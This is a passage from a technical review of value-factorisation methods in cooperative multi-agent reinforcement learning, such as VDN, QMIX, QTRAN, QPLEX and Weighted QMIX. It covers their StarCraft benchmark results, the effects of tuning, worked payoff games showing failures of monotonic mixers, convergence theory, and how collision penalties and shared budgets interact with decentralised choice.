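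They also state that a wide enough mixing network can approximate any monotonic function. This is too strong for a mixer with one hidden layer of ELUs. The slope of ELU never decreases, so with non-negative weights, raising one agent's utility can never reduce the effect of raising another's. Suppose the team earns 1 if at least one of two robots fetches a shelf. This payoff is monotonic, but the second robot adds nothing once the first has gone. When all joint actions are equally common, the mixer's best fit is the same as VDN's: 0.25 if neither robot goes, 0.75 if one goes and 1.25 if both go. A mixer with a different non-linearity, such as tanh, can fit this payoff.

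### The StarCraft experiments

QMIX became a standard method because of its results in StarCraft II battles. Each agent controls one unit and sees only what lies within a fixed radius of it, while the game's scripted AI controls the opposing army. The team earns points for damaging and killing enemy units, and a large bonus for winning.

In 2018, Rashid and colleagues compared the methods on six maps, with equal armies of three to nine units, and trained each method 20 times. Independent Q-learning never learned to win consistently. VDN roughly matched QMIX on a map with eight Marines per side, but a simple script that always attacks the nearest enemy won 95% of battles there. QMIX outperformed VDN most on two maps with mixed armies, where VDN fell short of the script's win rates of 45% and 70%. On the maps with Stalkers (ranged units) and Zealots (melee units that are strong against Stalkers),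 QMIX teams learned to block the enemy Zealots with their own while their Stalkers fired from a safe distance.

The 2020 paper turned these battles into a benchmark of 14 maps, the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), with up to 27 agents and a stronger opponent. The table gives median win rates in percent over five training runs on some of the maps.

| Team against enemy | Independent Q-learning | VDN | QMIX |
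|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots against the same | 10 | 84 | 97 |
| 20 Zerglings and 4 Banelings against the same | 99 | 94 | 85 |
| 5 Marines against 6 | 49 | 70 | 70 |
| 2 Colossi against 64 Zerglings | 7 | 21 | 58 |
| 10 mixed units against 12 (MMM2) | 0 | 1 | 69 |
| 27 Marines against 30 | 0 | 0 | 49 |
| 6 Hydralisks against 8 Zealots | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 6 Zealots against 24 Zerglings (Corridor) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

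QMIX had the highest average, and COMA, an early method that learns policies directly, did worse than all three. But independent learners did best with 24 agents on the Zergling and Baneling map, so QMIX's advantage did not always grow with team size.

Later analysis suggests that most of QMIX's benefit on maps with mixed armies came from flexible weights that are easy to train. The ability to represent curved functions, which determines the result in the two-step game, contributed little, although the 2018 ablations had suggested that QMIX needed both the state and a non-linear mixer on these maps. When Rashid and colleagues plotted the trained mixers, the team value was close to a weighted sum of the utilities at almost every time step. They then removed the non-linearity but kept both layers. The resulting mixer can represent only what a single linear layer can, yet it trained faster than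 the single layer and recovered most of QMIX's performance. Larger agent networks helped VDN but did not close the gap with QMIX.

### Can a mixer use the state if the agents cannot?

The definition of IGM refers only to the agents' histories, but QMIX's team value also depends on the state. Marchesini, Baisero and colleagues (2024), in *On Stateful Value Factorization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that the usual theory does not cover this case. Suppose two robots cannot tell whether a distant door is open. With the door open, the best joint action is to head for it, and with the door closed it is to take the detour. For robots that don't know, the best joint action is the one with the highest *average* value over the states that their histories leave possible:

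$$Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) = \mathbb{E}_{s \mid \mathbf{h}}\big[Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}, s, \mathbf{a})\big]$$

This can differ from the best joint action in the true state, so training on the true state might teach the robots to choose actions that only make sense with information they lack.

Marchesini and colleagues proved that the state introduces no such bias in QMIX. The utilities do not depend on the state, and the mixer is monotonic in them whatever the state is. The joint action $\mathbf{a}^*$ made up of the agents' own best actions therefore has the highest team value in every possible state:

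$$Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}, s, \mathbf{a}^*) \ge Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}, s, \mathbf{a}) \quad \text{for all } s \text{ and } \mathbf{a}$$

Averaging both sides over the states keeps the inequality, so $\mathbf{a}^*$ also has the highest average. The state can change how much a joint action is worth but not which one ranks first, so QMIX can't represent the true values in the door example, where the ranking changes with the state. Marchesini and colleagues could not extend their proof to Weighted QMIX, a variant that relaxes the monotonic restriction during training.

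It is unclear how much the mixer benefits from seeing the state. In the 2020 ablations, a mixer whose weights did not depend on the state did worse than QMIX, and very badly on one easy map. Marchesini and colleagues replaced the state with zeros or random noise on SMACLite, a lighter version of SMAC. Noise hurt QMIX considerably at first. After they retuned the training settings on one map, QMIX's average return was 15.8 with the state, 14.5 with noise and 14.7 with zeros. QPLEX, a more flexible relative of QMIX, did better with zeros (18.3) than with the state (16.2). Part of the state's apparent benefit may therefore come from training settings chosen for the version that uses it. Amato calls it an open question what extra information a mixer should receive.

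### How much of the later progress was tuning

Many researchers went on to propose variants of QMIX with a looser monotonic restriction, and reported higher win rates on SMAC. Hu, Harding and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, noticed that the code for these variants also differed from QMIX's in ways that had nothing to do with the mixer. They tested such choices one at a time on QMIX itself:

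- Adam, a different gradient-descent optimiser, raised the win rate on Corridor by 100 percentage points when the algorithm collected battles in parallel.
- Training targets that combine rewards from several future steps sped up learning, but giving distant steps too much weight made it unstable.
- A replay buffer of 5,000 episodes gave more stable learning than one of 20,000, because old episodes go out of date quickly when the whole team is changing.
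- On the Hydralisk map, reducing random exploration over 500,000 steps instead of 100,000 raised the win rate by 38 points, but stretching it to a million made training collapse.

With settings tuned for each map, QMIX won at least 90% of battles on every SMAC map. Its win rate rose from 0 to 100% on Corridor and from 0 to 93% on the Hydralisk map, with the same monotonic mixer. QMIX failed on these maps in 2020 because of how it was trained, so those failures did not show a limit on what it can represent.

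Hu and colleagues then tuned one group of settings for each algorithm and repeated the comparison on nine hard maps and a predator-prey game. QMIX averaged 94.9%, QPLEX 92.5%, VDN 91.2% and Weighted QMIX 90.5%. The looser variants no longer had an advantage over QMIX, and QMIX had only a small one over VDN's plain sum. Most of that lead comes from one map, where QMIX won 75% of battles and VDN won 43%, and which was one of the two maps they used for tuning.

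They also argue that the monotonic restriction speeds up learning. They tested this with two methods that learn policies directly and use a mixer only to evaluate them, so neither requires IGM. Both learned more slowly on SMAC when the absolute value was removed from the mixer. They attribute this to SMAC's rewards, which are easy to split among the agents because damage and kills can be credited to the units that caused them. If they are right, the restriction excludes only mixers that are unnecessary for SMAC, but it could exclude the correct mixer for a task with a different reward structure.

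### Where QMIX stands now

SMAC is a weak test of how well agents cope with hidden information, because a fixed sequence of moves is often enough to win. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained agents that could observe only the time step and their own identifier. These agents still won often on many maps, and on some they matched agents with normal observations. At least one of QMIX and MAPPO, a popular method that learns policies directly, found a good policy from these inputs on all but four maps. The replacement benchmark, SMACv2, draws new unit types and starting positions for every battle.

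In current comparisons, standard QMIX is a baseline that newer methods usually beat. *MAGIC*, a 2026 paper that proposes a method of the same name, includes both QMIX and MAPPO in its comparisons. The table shows the paper's average win rates alongside those Hu and colleagues reached by tuning QMIX for each map.

| Map | QMIX in *MAGIC* (2026) | MAPPO in *MAGIC* | Tuned QMIX in Hu and colleagues |
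|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots a side | 92.4 | 94.1 | 100 |
| 5 Marines against 6 | 78.5 | 90.5 | 90 |
| MMM2 | 74.2 | 81.4 | 100 |
| 6 Hydralisks against 8 Zealots | 58.6 | 71.2 | 93 |
| Corridor | 48.2 | 54.8 | 100 |
| SMACv2, Protoss, 5 against 5 | 36.8 | 47.5 | not tested |

MAPPO beats QMIX on every map in the first two columns, and the new method beats both, with 66.5% on the SMACv2 map. But on the older maps, QMIX scores well below what tuned QMIX achieved years earlier. The columns are not strictly comparable, since Hu and colleagues reported the best median reached during training and *MAGIC* reports final averages. Even so, the 50-point gap between the QMIX scores on Corridor suggests that MAPPO's lead there depends on how QMIX was set up. The SMACv2 result is harder to attribute to QMIX's setup, because the table has no stronger QMIX score for that map.

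The amount of training also matters. MAPPO learns only from fresh experience, while QMIX can reuse old episodes. *Episodic Memory Temporal Consistency for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that MAPPO made very slow progress on three SMAC maps compared with the paper's own method, which builds on value decomposition. *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method that, like MAPPO, learns policies directly, and that does significantly better than MAPPO on SMACv2.

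Later work supports the warning about tuning. Marchesini and colleagues found that a well-tuned QMIX was competitive with QPLEX on SMACLite, and some newer studies, including *MA-JEPA* (2026), start from the tuned code. The stronger result, that QMIX beats all its variants, has not lasted. *QSIM* (2026) reports higher and steadier win rates on SMAC after correcting QMIX's tendency to overestimate values. *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports gains on every SMACv2 task it tried by keeping track of good alternatives to the current best joint action. Both papers address how QMIX learns, and neither result depends on showing that the monotonic restriction was the obstacle.

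*Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares QMIX with a method designed for team values that are not monotonic, and the two reach similar win rates on SMACv2. The paper attributes this to the rewards SMACv2 inherits from SMAC, which make the payoffs nearly monotonic. StarCraft battles therefore can't show how much worse QMIX performs on tasks where one agent's best action depends on what another does at the same time.

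## Team values that a sum or a monotonic mixture cannot represent

A team value is *monotonic* if each agent's ranking of its own actions stays the same whatever its teammates do. It is *non-monotonic* if an agent's ranking depends on what a teammate does at the same time. The robots at the crossing in the first section have a non-monotonic team value because robot 1 should go if robot 2 waits, and wait if robot 2 goes.

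Neither VDN nor QMIX can represent such values exactly, but the agents may still choose well. Suppose two robots earn 9 if both choose A, 5 if both choose B and 0 if they differ. Action A is also better on average across the other robot's actions, so the closest sum and the closest monotonic mixture both rank it first. The agents can choose badly when a mismatch carries a large penalty.

### The three-by-three game

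Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, used a one-step game with these payoffs:

| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: A** | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| **Agent 1: B** | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| **Agent 1: C** | −12 | 0 | 0 |

VDN and QMIX trained for 20,000 steps with completely random actions. The table gives the team values they learned for some of the joint actions.

| Agent 1, agent 2 | Payoff | VDN | QMIX |
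|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 8 | −5.42 | −8.08 |
| A, B | −12 | −4.57 | −8.08 |
| B, A | −12 | −4.35 | −8.08 |
| B, B | 0 | −3.51 | 0.01 |
| B, C | 0 | −3.63 | 0.03 |
| C, B | 0 | −3.02 | 0.01 |

VDN's agents choose C and B, and QMIX's choose B and C. Both teams earn 0 instead of 8.

QMIX's value of about −8 arises because it ranks A last for both agents, so the value of (A, A) can't exceed the value of any other joint action that includes A. The closest fit with this ranking gives all five joint actions that include A their average payoff, (8 − 4 × 12)/5 = −8.

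*Weighted QMIX* (Rashid, Farquhar et al., 2020) mistakenly presents this game as one in which even the best monotonic fit picks the wrong joint action. A monotonic fit can give (A, A) its true value of 8 and every other joint action −6, for a total squared error of 288. The fit QMIX learned has an error of about 320, and the one the paper gives as the best has an error of 400. QMIX's mixer can come arbitrarily close to the fit with error 288, so the failure comes from training. Early on, A does worse on average than B and C, which probably pushes A's utilities down. Once A ranks last for both agents, no small adjustment improves the fit.

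A slightly different game does show a limit of the restriction itself. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* raises the payoff of (B, B) to 3 and of (C, C) to 5. The best monotonic fit now ranks (C, C) first, with a mean squared error of 36.2. The best monotonic fit that ranks (A, A) first has an error of 45.6. Even with perfect training on uniform data, the team would therefore earn 5 instead of 8.

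### Why the best joint action can look bad

An agent's estimate of how good action A is depends on what its teammate does during learning. In the game that Son and colleagues use, if the teammate chooses A with probability $p$, an agent that chooses A earns $8p - 12(1-p) = 20p - 12$ on average, and an agent that chooses B or C earns $-12p$. Action A is therefore better only if $p$ is above 3/8. A teammate that acts at random chooses A a third of the time, so A averages −5.33 and the other actions average −4.

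In *relative overgeneralisation*, agents settle on actions that do tolerably well with many of their teammates' actions, and avoid an action that is part of the best joint action but does badly with most other teammate actions. VDN is prone to this because its utilities rank each action by its average target over the teammates' actions in the data.

The ranking therefore changes with the data. Suppose both agents currently prefer B and explore 5% of the time, choosing at random among all three actions when they do. Each then chooses A in about 1.7% of steps, so the average payoff is −11.7 for A and −0.2 for B. If both agents prefer A instead, the averages are 7.3 for A and −11.6 for B. Either preference therefore sustains itself, and less exploration makes it harder for the agents to switch from B to A.

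### What theory says about convergence

Ordinary Q-learning converges because each update, on average, shrinks the distance between any two sets of estimates to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size. Wang and colleagues proved that VDN lacks this property because it has to fit each new set of targets with a sum. Its values can therefore grow without bound on uniformly random data, as in the two-state problem described earlier.

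QMIX lacks the property too. Suppose two robots that meet head-on receive a reward of 1 if they keep to the same side and 0 otherwise. Rashid and colleagues point out that this payoff has two equally good monotonic fits. Each fit assigns one of the successful joint actions its true value of 1 and assigns 1/3 to each of the other three. The update therefore has no unique result.

When the agents explore little, VDN has stable values that yield the optimal policy, but training may not reach them. In the three-by-three game, for example, the preference for A is stable and yields the optimal policy, but the preference for B is also stable.

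Wang and colleagues also analysed a method that can represent every team value compatible with IGM. They proved that if the data contain every joint action, repeated fitting converges to the optimal values from any starting point. This theorem, like the others, covers only problems in which each agent's observation reveals the state. Without an assumption like this, finding an optimal policy over an infinite horizon is incomputable.

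In experiments on fixed StarCraft datasets, QTRAN and QPLEX, the two methods closest to this ideal, did much better than VDN. But the proof assumes that every round finds the best possible fit. Neural networks improve their fit in small steps, starting from the agents' current greedy joint action, and can stop improving before reaching the best fit.

### Weighted QMIX: fitting some joint actions more closely

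QMIX's loss treats an error on a terrible joint action as seriously as an error on the best one. Rashid and colleagues multiply each squared error by a weight:

$$L = \sum_{\mathbf{a}} w(s,\mathbf{a})\,\big(y(s,\mathbf{a}) - Q_{tot}(s,\mathbf{a})\big)^2$$

In the ideal version, the best joint action has weight 1 and all others have a smaller weight $\alpha$. Take the game with payoffs of 3 and 5 on the diagonal. With equal weights, the fit that ranks (A, A) first has a total squared error of 410, and the fit that picks (C, C) has 326. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, the errors become 41 and 263, so the right fit wins. (Refitting the wrong one to the new weights still leaves its error above 100.)

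The best joint action is unknown during training, so Rashid and colleagues tested two approximate weightings. *Central weighting* gives full weight to the agents' current choice and to any joint action whose target exceeds the estimated value of that choice. *Optimistic weighting* gives full weight to every joint action that $Q_{tot}$ underestimates.

Both versions also train a second team value, $\hat{Q}$, with a mixer that has no restriction on its weights. The monotonic $Q_{tot}$ proposes the next joint action, and $\hat{Q}$ evaluates it:

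$$y = r + \gamma\, \hat{Q}\big(s', \arg\max_{\mathbf{b}} Q_{tot}(s',\mathbf{b})\big)$$

The agents still act on their own utilities after training, and $\hat{Q}$ is no longer needed.

Rashid and colleagues tested Weighted QMIX on a task in which eight predators hunt prey. Two predators must attempt a capture together, and the team loses 2 points if one tries alone. QMIX never achieved a positive return. Both versions of Weighted QMIX solved the task, faster than QTRAN. Neither the weights nor the unrestricted value alone was enough to solve it.

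On StarCraft, weighting made training less sensitive to exploration. When agents reduced their random exploration over a million steps instead of 50,000, both versions of Weighted QMIX significantly outperformed QMIX on two easier maps. On the Hydralisk map, only Weighted QMIX with the longer schedule learned a good policy. But on Corridor, Weighted QMIX did worse than QMIX until Rashid and colleagues changed the architecture of $\hat{Q}$.

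The proof requires a small $\alpha$ because its bound divides by the number of joint actions, $|A|^N$, which is almost ten million for ten robots with five actions each. The bound is sufficient but may be far stricter than necessary. In practice, Rashid and colleagues used 0.1 for the hunting task and 0.5 or 0.75 for StarCraft, where performance dropped considerably when $\alpha$ was too low.

There is also a gap in the guarantee. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* gives a game in which central weighting does not keep the agents at the best joint action for any $\alpha$. A smaller example shows how this can happen:

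| | Robot 2: A | Robot 2: B |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1: A** | 4 | 0 |
| **Robot 1: B** | 3 | 3 |

Suppose the agents have found (A, A), which has weight 1. To rank A above B for robot 1, the fit must give (A, B) at least as high a value as (B, B), although their payoffs are 0 and 3. The smallest weighted error with this ranking is $4.5\alpha$. To rank B above A, the fit only has to raise (B, A) from 3 to 4, which gives an error of $\alpha$. The second ranking therefore has the smaller error, however small $\alpha$ is. The joint actions (A, A) and (B, A) then tie for the highest team value, a case the proof does not cover. Robot 1 chooses B, and the team earns 3.

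### QTRAN and QPLEX: restricting only the maximum

QTRAN tries to enforce IGM without restricting the shape of the team value. It trains an unrestricted team value $Q(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})$, a utility for each agent, and a correction $V(\mathbf{h})$ for the information the agents lack. Son and colleagues proved that IGM holds if

$$\sum_i Q_i(h_i,a_i) + V(\mathbf{h}) \;\ge\; Q(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) \quad \text{for every joint action } \mathbf{a}$$

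with equality when every agent takes its own best action. The left side is highest at that joint action, where it equals the true team value. Everywhere else, the true value is no higher than the left side, so no joint action can be better.

In the three-by-three game, QTRAN learned the payoffs almost exactly, and its agents chose (A, A). The sum of their utilities was 8.00 for (A, A) and 6.13 for (A, B), whose actual payoff is −12. The condition allows this overestimate because (A, B) still ranks below (A, A).

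During training, QTRAN adds a penalty to the loss when the condition fails, so the trained networks may satisfy it only approximately. Son and colleagues also found the inequality too loose to guide the utilities of poor joint actions. Their second version, QTRAN-alt, adds the stricter condition that, whatever the teammates do, the two sides must be equal for at least one of each agent's actions.

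They compared QTRAN and QTRAN-alt with VDN and QMIX on a hunting task with two or four predators. A joint capture earned a reward of 1, and a solo capture incurred a penalty of 0.5, 1 or 1.5. All the methods learned to hunt when the penalty was 0.5. With four predators and a higher penalty, VDN and QMIX learned to run away from the prey. At the highest penalty, the original QTRAN did not reach a positive reward either, while QTRAN-alt was still improving after ten million steps. Amato notes that newer methods often outperform QTRAN, and that QTRAN's proofs do not show that it can represent every team value compatible with IGM.

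QPLEX builds IGM into the network. It writes the team value as

$$Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) = V(\mathbf{h}) + A(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}), \qquad A(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) \le 0$$

and makes the *advantage* $A$ equal zero when every agent takes its own best action. That joint action always has the highest team value, and all the others can have any lower value. If both agents prefer A in the three-by-three game, QPLEX can represent the payoffs exactly, with $V = 8$ and advantages of −20 and −8.

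If both agents start out preferring B, however, QPLEX cannot assign any joint action a higher value than (B, B), whose true reward is 0. With uniform data, the closest fit gives both (A, A) and (B, B) a value of 4. The fit overestimates (B, B) to reduce its error on the best joint action, (A, A). *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* identifies several suboptimal joint actions at which QPLEX can settle in this way. QPLEX can therefore fail to learn the correct values even though it can represent them. It also failed the eight-predator task in the experiments by Rashid and colleagues.

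### PairVDN: values for pairs of agents

Another repair is to give up separate utilities. Buzzard (2025), in *PairVDN*, arranges the agents in a ring and learns a value for each neighbouring pair:

$$Q_{tot} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} Q_{i,i+1}\big((o_i,o_{i+1}),\,(a_i,a_{i+1})\big)$$

Here $o_i$ is agent $i$'s current observation, and agent 1 follows agent $N$. This is a simple *coordination graph*, a team value made up of terms for small groups of agents. CG-CMARL, a constrained method covered in a later section, also uses one.

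PairVDN can represent everything VDN can, and it can also make a joint action valuable only if neighbours choose the same action. PairVDN and QMIX can each represent some team values that the other cannot. PairVDN's fixed ring is a limitation because only neighbours share a term. In a team of four, a term for robots 1 and 2 can penalise a collision between them, but robots 1 and 3 have no term in common. Buzzard suggested pairing each agent with whichever is closest at the time, but did not test this.

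Each action now appears in two terms, so the agents can't maximise the sum separately. PairVDN uses dynamic programming. It fixes agent 1's action and moves along the ring, storing the best total so far for each possible action of the latest agent:

$$G_{k+1}(a_1,a_{k+1}) = \max_{a_k}\big[\,G_k(a_1,a_k) + Q_{k,k+1}(a_k,a_{k+1})\,\big]$$

After the last agent, the search adds the term that links back to agent 1 and picks the best total. The number of operations grows as $N|A|^3$, so ten robots with five actions each need about 1,250, compared with checking all 9,765,625 joint actions. But the search needs every agent's observation at every time step, so the agents cannot act independently after deployment.

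Buzzard tested PairVDN in three environments. In Box Jump, which he designed, each agent is a box that can move sideways or jump. The team's total reward is the greatest height any box reaches, so the boxes have to build a tower. All methods did about equally well with eight boxes. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the total reward with 16 boxes, over 20 episodes of 1,000 steps.

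| | Boxes can rotate | Boxes cannot rotate |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 1.197 ± 0.013 | 1.225 ± 0.032 |
| Independent Q-learning | 1.212 ± 0.016 | 1.228 ± 0.045 |
| QMIX | 1.033 ± 0.000 | 1.033 ± 0.000 |
| VDN | 1.235 ± 0.028 | 1.258 ± 0.026 |
| PairVDN | 1.271 ± 0.019 | 1.294 ± 0.032 |

PairVDN came first, and its boxes stayed together for longer than VDN's, but its lead over VDN was small, 0.036 in both columns. The standard deviations measure variation between episodes, so they do not show whether another training run would give the same ranking. QMIX did worse than random actions because its training became unstable, so its result is a poor test of the monotonic restriction.

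No method did well in the other two environments. All performed very poorly in Cooking Zoo, a kitchen game with rare rewards, and little better than chance in Simple Spread, where agents must cover target locations without colliding. Buzzard's networks were small and had no memory, which may explain both results.

### Removing the restriction, or fitting in rounds

In *Beyond Monotonicity*, Hu, Cui and colleagues (2025) removed the restriction on QMIX's mixing weights and left the rest of the network unchanged. The mixer can then fit any payoffs, even when the actions that the agents' utilities rank highest form a bad joint action. With uniformly random data, the loss does not favour utilities that satisfy IGM. Hu, Cui and colleagues argue that mostly greedy exploration does favour them, because the data then depend on the utilities.

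In a version of the three-by-three game where (A, A) pays 12, the unrestricted mixer learned all the payoffs and its agents chose (A, A), while QMIX's agents earned 0. In a game with an alternative worth 10, the unrestricted mixer's agents again earned 12, while QMIX's agents earned 10.

Their proof does not explain these results. They claim that any utilities that violate IGM but fit the payoffs perfectly are an unstable point of the loss, so training moves away from them. One step assumes that some agent can always improve the payoff by switching its own action. This fails at (B, B) in the three-by-three game, where any single switch to A lowers the team's payoff by 12. A more basic problem is that the loss is an average of squared errors and can't be negative. A point with zero loss is therefore a minimum, and training can't reduce the loss by moving away from it.

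The unrestricted version also beat QMIX, QPLEX and QTRAN on three StarCraft maps and three football tasks. But without IGM, the agents' separate choices no longer give the maximum that the usual training target needs, so Hu, Cui and colleagues used the joint action the agents actually took next. They also combined rewards from several future steps and added a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states. These changes could account for part of the gain. Tuned QMIX has won every battle on Corridor, one of the three maps, so a monotonic mixer's representational limits can't explain a lead there.

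*Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* keeps the monotonic mixer but uses it several times per decision. The first round works like QMIX and produces a joint action $\mathbf{a}^{1}$. The target in each later round $k$ is the improvement over the previous round's choice:

$$\max\big\{\hat{Q}(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) - \hat{Q}(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}^{k-1}),\; 0\big\}$$

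In the game with payoffs of 3 and 5 on the diagonal, the agents pick (C, C), worth 5, in the first round. In the second round, (A, A) has a target of 8 − 5 = 3 and every other joint action has a target of 0. These targets are monotonic, so the agents find (A, A). The method stops when a round brings no improvement.

With eight predators, it was the only method tested whose predators still hunted successfully when the penalty for a solo capture rose to 5. But each agent needs the whole team's choice from the previous round, and the stopping rule uses the central value $\hat{Q}$. The paper compares the method to several rounds of communication. Like PairVDN, it solves the coordination problem partly by no longer having agents act independently.

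### Are real tasks close enough to monotonic?

One defence of QMIX is that its restriction rarely excludes anything important and makes learning easier. Results on the original StarCraft (SMAC) maps support this. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* counts QMIX among the best methods on three maps, and Weighted QMIX, QPLEX and QTRAN on one each. The paper's explanation is that one unit's action in a single step has little effect on the battle. Researchers also still use the restriction in new methods. For example, *Multi-Agent Cross-Entropy Method with Monotonic Nonlinear Critic Decomposition* (2025) combines its agents' values with a monotonic network modelled on QMIX.

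The reply fails on the hunting tasks when solo captures are penalized. With no penalty, all the methods in the same paper did well. With a penalty of 2, Weighted QMIX was the only existing method that performed adequately, and with a penalty of 5, all the existing methods learned to avoid capturing. The rules and the number of agents were otherwise the same, so the difference in results came from the size of the penalty.

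Team size matters too. Extend the three-by-three game to $N$ agents, who earn 8 if all choose A, 0 if none does, and $-c$ otherwise. (This extension is illustrative.) If the agents explore at random, VDN ranks A first only if

$$c < \frac{8}{2^{N-1} - 1}$$

The largest tolerable penalty is almost 8 with two agents, about 1.14 with four and 0.016 with ten. The problem should be less severe in tasks that need only two agents to cooperate at a time, but the one-step experiments in *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* follow the same pattern. In random games where every agent had to agree, QTRAN and Weighted QMIX earned moderate rewards with three agents, but existing methods rarely earned a positive reward with five.

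A large penalty for unsafe combinations of actions can make a nearly monotonic task strongly non-monotonic, as the collision game in the next section shows.

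## Why a limit on the whole team does not split into separate choices

IGM guarantees that the agents' separate choices form the best of *all* joint actions. A constraint removes some joint actions, and IGM does not determine which remaining one is best.

Suppose two robots must each go through a left or a right door. This example, like the others in this section, is illustrative. The left door is quicker, so each robot that uses it adds 3 to the team value, while each robot that uses the right door adds 2. VDN can represent these values exactly. Each robot's utility is higher for the left door, and the best joint action is for both to go left, which is worth 6. Now add a rule that the robots may not use the same door. The best allowed joint actions send one robot through each door and are worth 5. But each robot's utilities still rank left first, so if each robot chooses its highest-utility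 door, both go left and break the rule, even though the utilities represent the team values exactly.

If $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of allowed joint actions, the team needs to find

$$\max_{\mathbf{a} \in \mathcal{C}} \; Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})$$

A designer can move the rule into the reward, which makes the maximisation unconstrained again, or remove actions before the agents choose.

### A fixed penalty for collisions

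Make the two doors equally good, so that the team earns 1 whichever doors the robots use. The designer then subtracts a penalty of 11 for a collision:

| | Robot 2: left | Robot 2: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1: left** | −10 | 1 |
| **Robot 1: right** | 1 | −10 |

All four payoffs were equal before the penalty, so a sum could represent them. The penalty makes the team value non-monotonic, because each robot should now go left only if the other goes right.

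If all four joint actions are equally common in the data, each robot's average reward is −4.5 for either door. VDN's best fit is then −4.5 for every joint action, so all four tie. Robots that break the tie at random collide half the time. Raising the penalty doesn't help, because a penalty of $p$ still gives every joint action the same fitted value, $1 - p/2$.

A monotonic mixer can fit the payoffs more closely. VDN's total squared error is 121, and the lowest error for a monotonic fit is about 80.7. But four different fits reach it:

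| Left, left | Left, right | Right, left | Right, right | The robots choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6.33 | 1 | −6.33 | −6.33 | left, right (safe) |
| −6.33 | −6.33 | 1 | −6.33 | right, left (safe) |
| −2.67 | −2.67 | −2.67 | −10 | left, left (collision) |
| −10 | −2.67 | −2.67 | −2.67 | right, right (collision) |

In the first row, robot 1 prefers left and robot 2 prefers right. The joint action (right, left) combines their less preferred actions, so its fitted value can't exceed that of either collision. The closest fit gives all three joint actions their average payoff, (1 − 10 − 10)/3 = −6.33. In the third row, both robots prefer left, so the fitted value of (left, left) must be at least as high as that of either safe pair. The closest fit gives these three their average payoff, (−10 + 1 + 1)/3 = −2.67. Rashid and colleagues use the game of keeping to the same side as an example. It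 also has four best fits, but they list only the two that rank a successful joint action first.

QMIX's standard mixer avoids the two collision fits because of the limit on its ELU units described earlier. In the third row, switching robot 1 from right to left adds 7.33 if robot 2 goes right but nothing if robot 2 goes left. Left is robot 2's preferred door, and an ELU mixer can't represent an effect that shrinks when the other robot switches to the door it prefers. A mixer with tanh units doesn't have this limit, so it can still produce the collision fits. The ELU mixer also doesn't help two robots that share a network, have the same history and lack identifiers, because they always choose the same door.

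The best fit also depends on how common each joint action is in the data. Suppose each safe pair makes up 40% of the data and each collision 10%. For a general monotonic mixer, the collision fits now have a lower mean squared error than the safe fits, 10.8 against 16.1. More safe experience makes the result worse because a safe fit has to group one of the now-common safe pairs with the collisions. If one safe pair makes up 70% of the data and the other three joint actions 10% each, the fit that selects the common pair is best, with an error of 8.1 against 10.8 for the collision fits.

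VDN's tie also disappears once the robots choose one door more often than the other. If robot 2 goes right 90% of the time, robot 1 averages −0.1 for left and −8.9 for right, so it goes left, which in turn makes right the better choice for robot 2. If both robots currently go left 90% of the time, each averages −8.9 for left and −0.1 for right. When VDN refits to these data, both robots switch to the right door and collide there instead.

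Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied a game with the same structure, which pays 1 for different actions and 0 for the same action. They proved that no value decomposition method satisfying IGM can represent it. Their proof requires *every* best joint action to consist of the agents' own best actions. If only one best joint action has to meet this condition, robot 1 can prefer left and robot 2 right, so the theorem does not show that the robots must choose badly. In experiments, VDN, QMIX and QPLEX all failed to fit the payoffs exactly. Fu and colleagues also tested Bridge, a longer game in which two agents must cross a narrow bridge in opposite directions, so one has to wait. Over three training runs, QMIX averaged a reward of −1.18 and QPLEX −1.48, compared with a best possible reward of −0.48.

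A penalty can also make a team too cautious. Suppose the robots can also wait, and the team earns 0.5 if only one robot goes and 0 if both wait. On uniform data, each door averages (−10 + 1 + 0.5)/3 = −2.83 and waiting averages 0.33, so VDN's robots both wait. *Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration* (Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues, 2024) reports similar behaviour in a method that adjusts its penalty during training. Some of its agents stood still early on to avoid collisions and eventually failed the task.

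### One price for a shared budget

The usual penalised reward for a budget is $r - \lambda c$, where $\lambda$ is the penalty per unit of cost. Suppose ten identical robots each choose either a fast route, with a reward of 10 and a cost of 1, or a slow route, with a reward of 4 and no cost. Their total cost may not exceed 4.

After the penalty, the fast route is worth $10 - \lambda$ and the slow route is worth 4, so every robot switches at the same penalty, $\lambda = 6$.

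| | Robots on the fast route | Total reward | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price below 6 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Price above 6 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Best choice within the limit | 4 | 64 | 4 |

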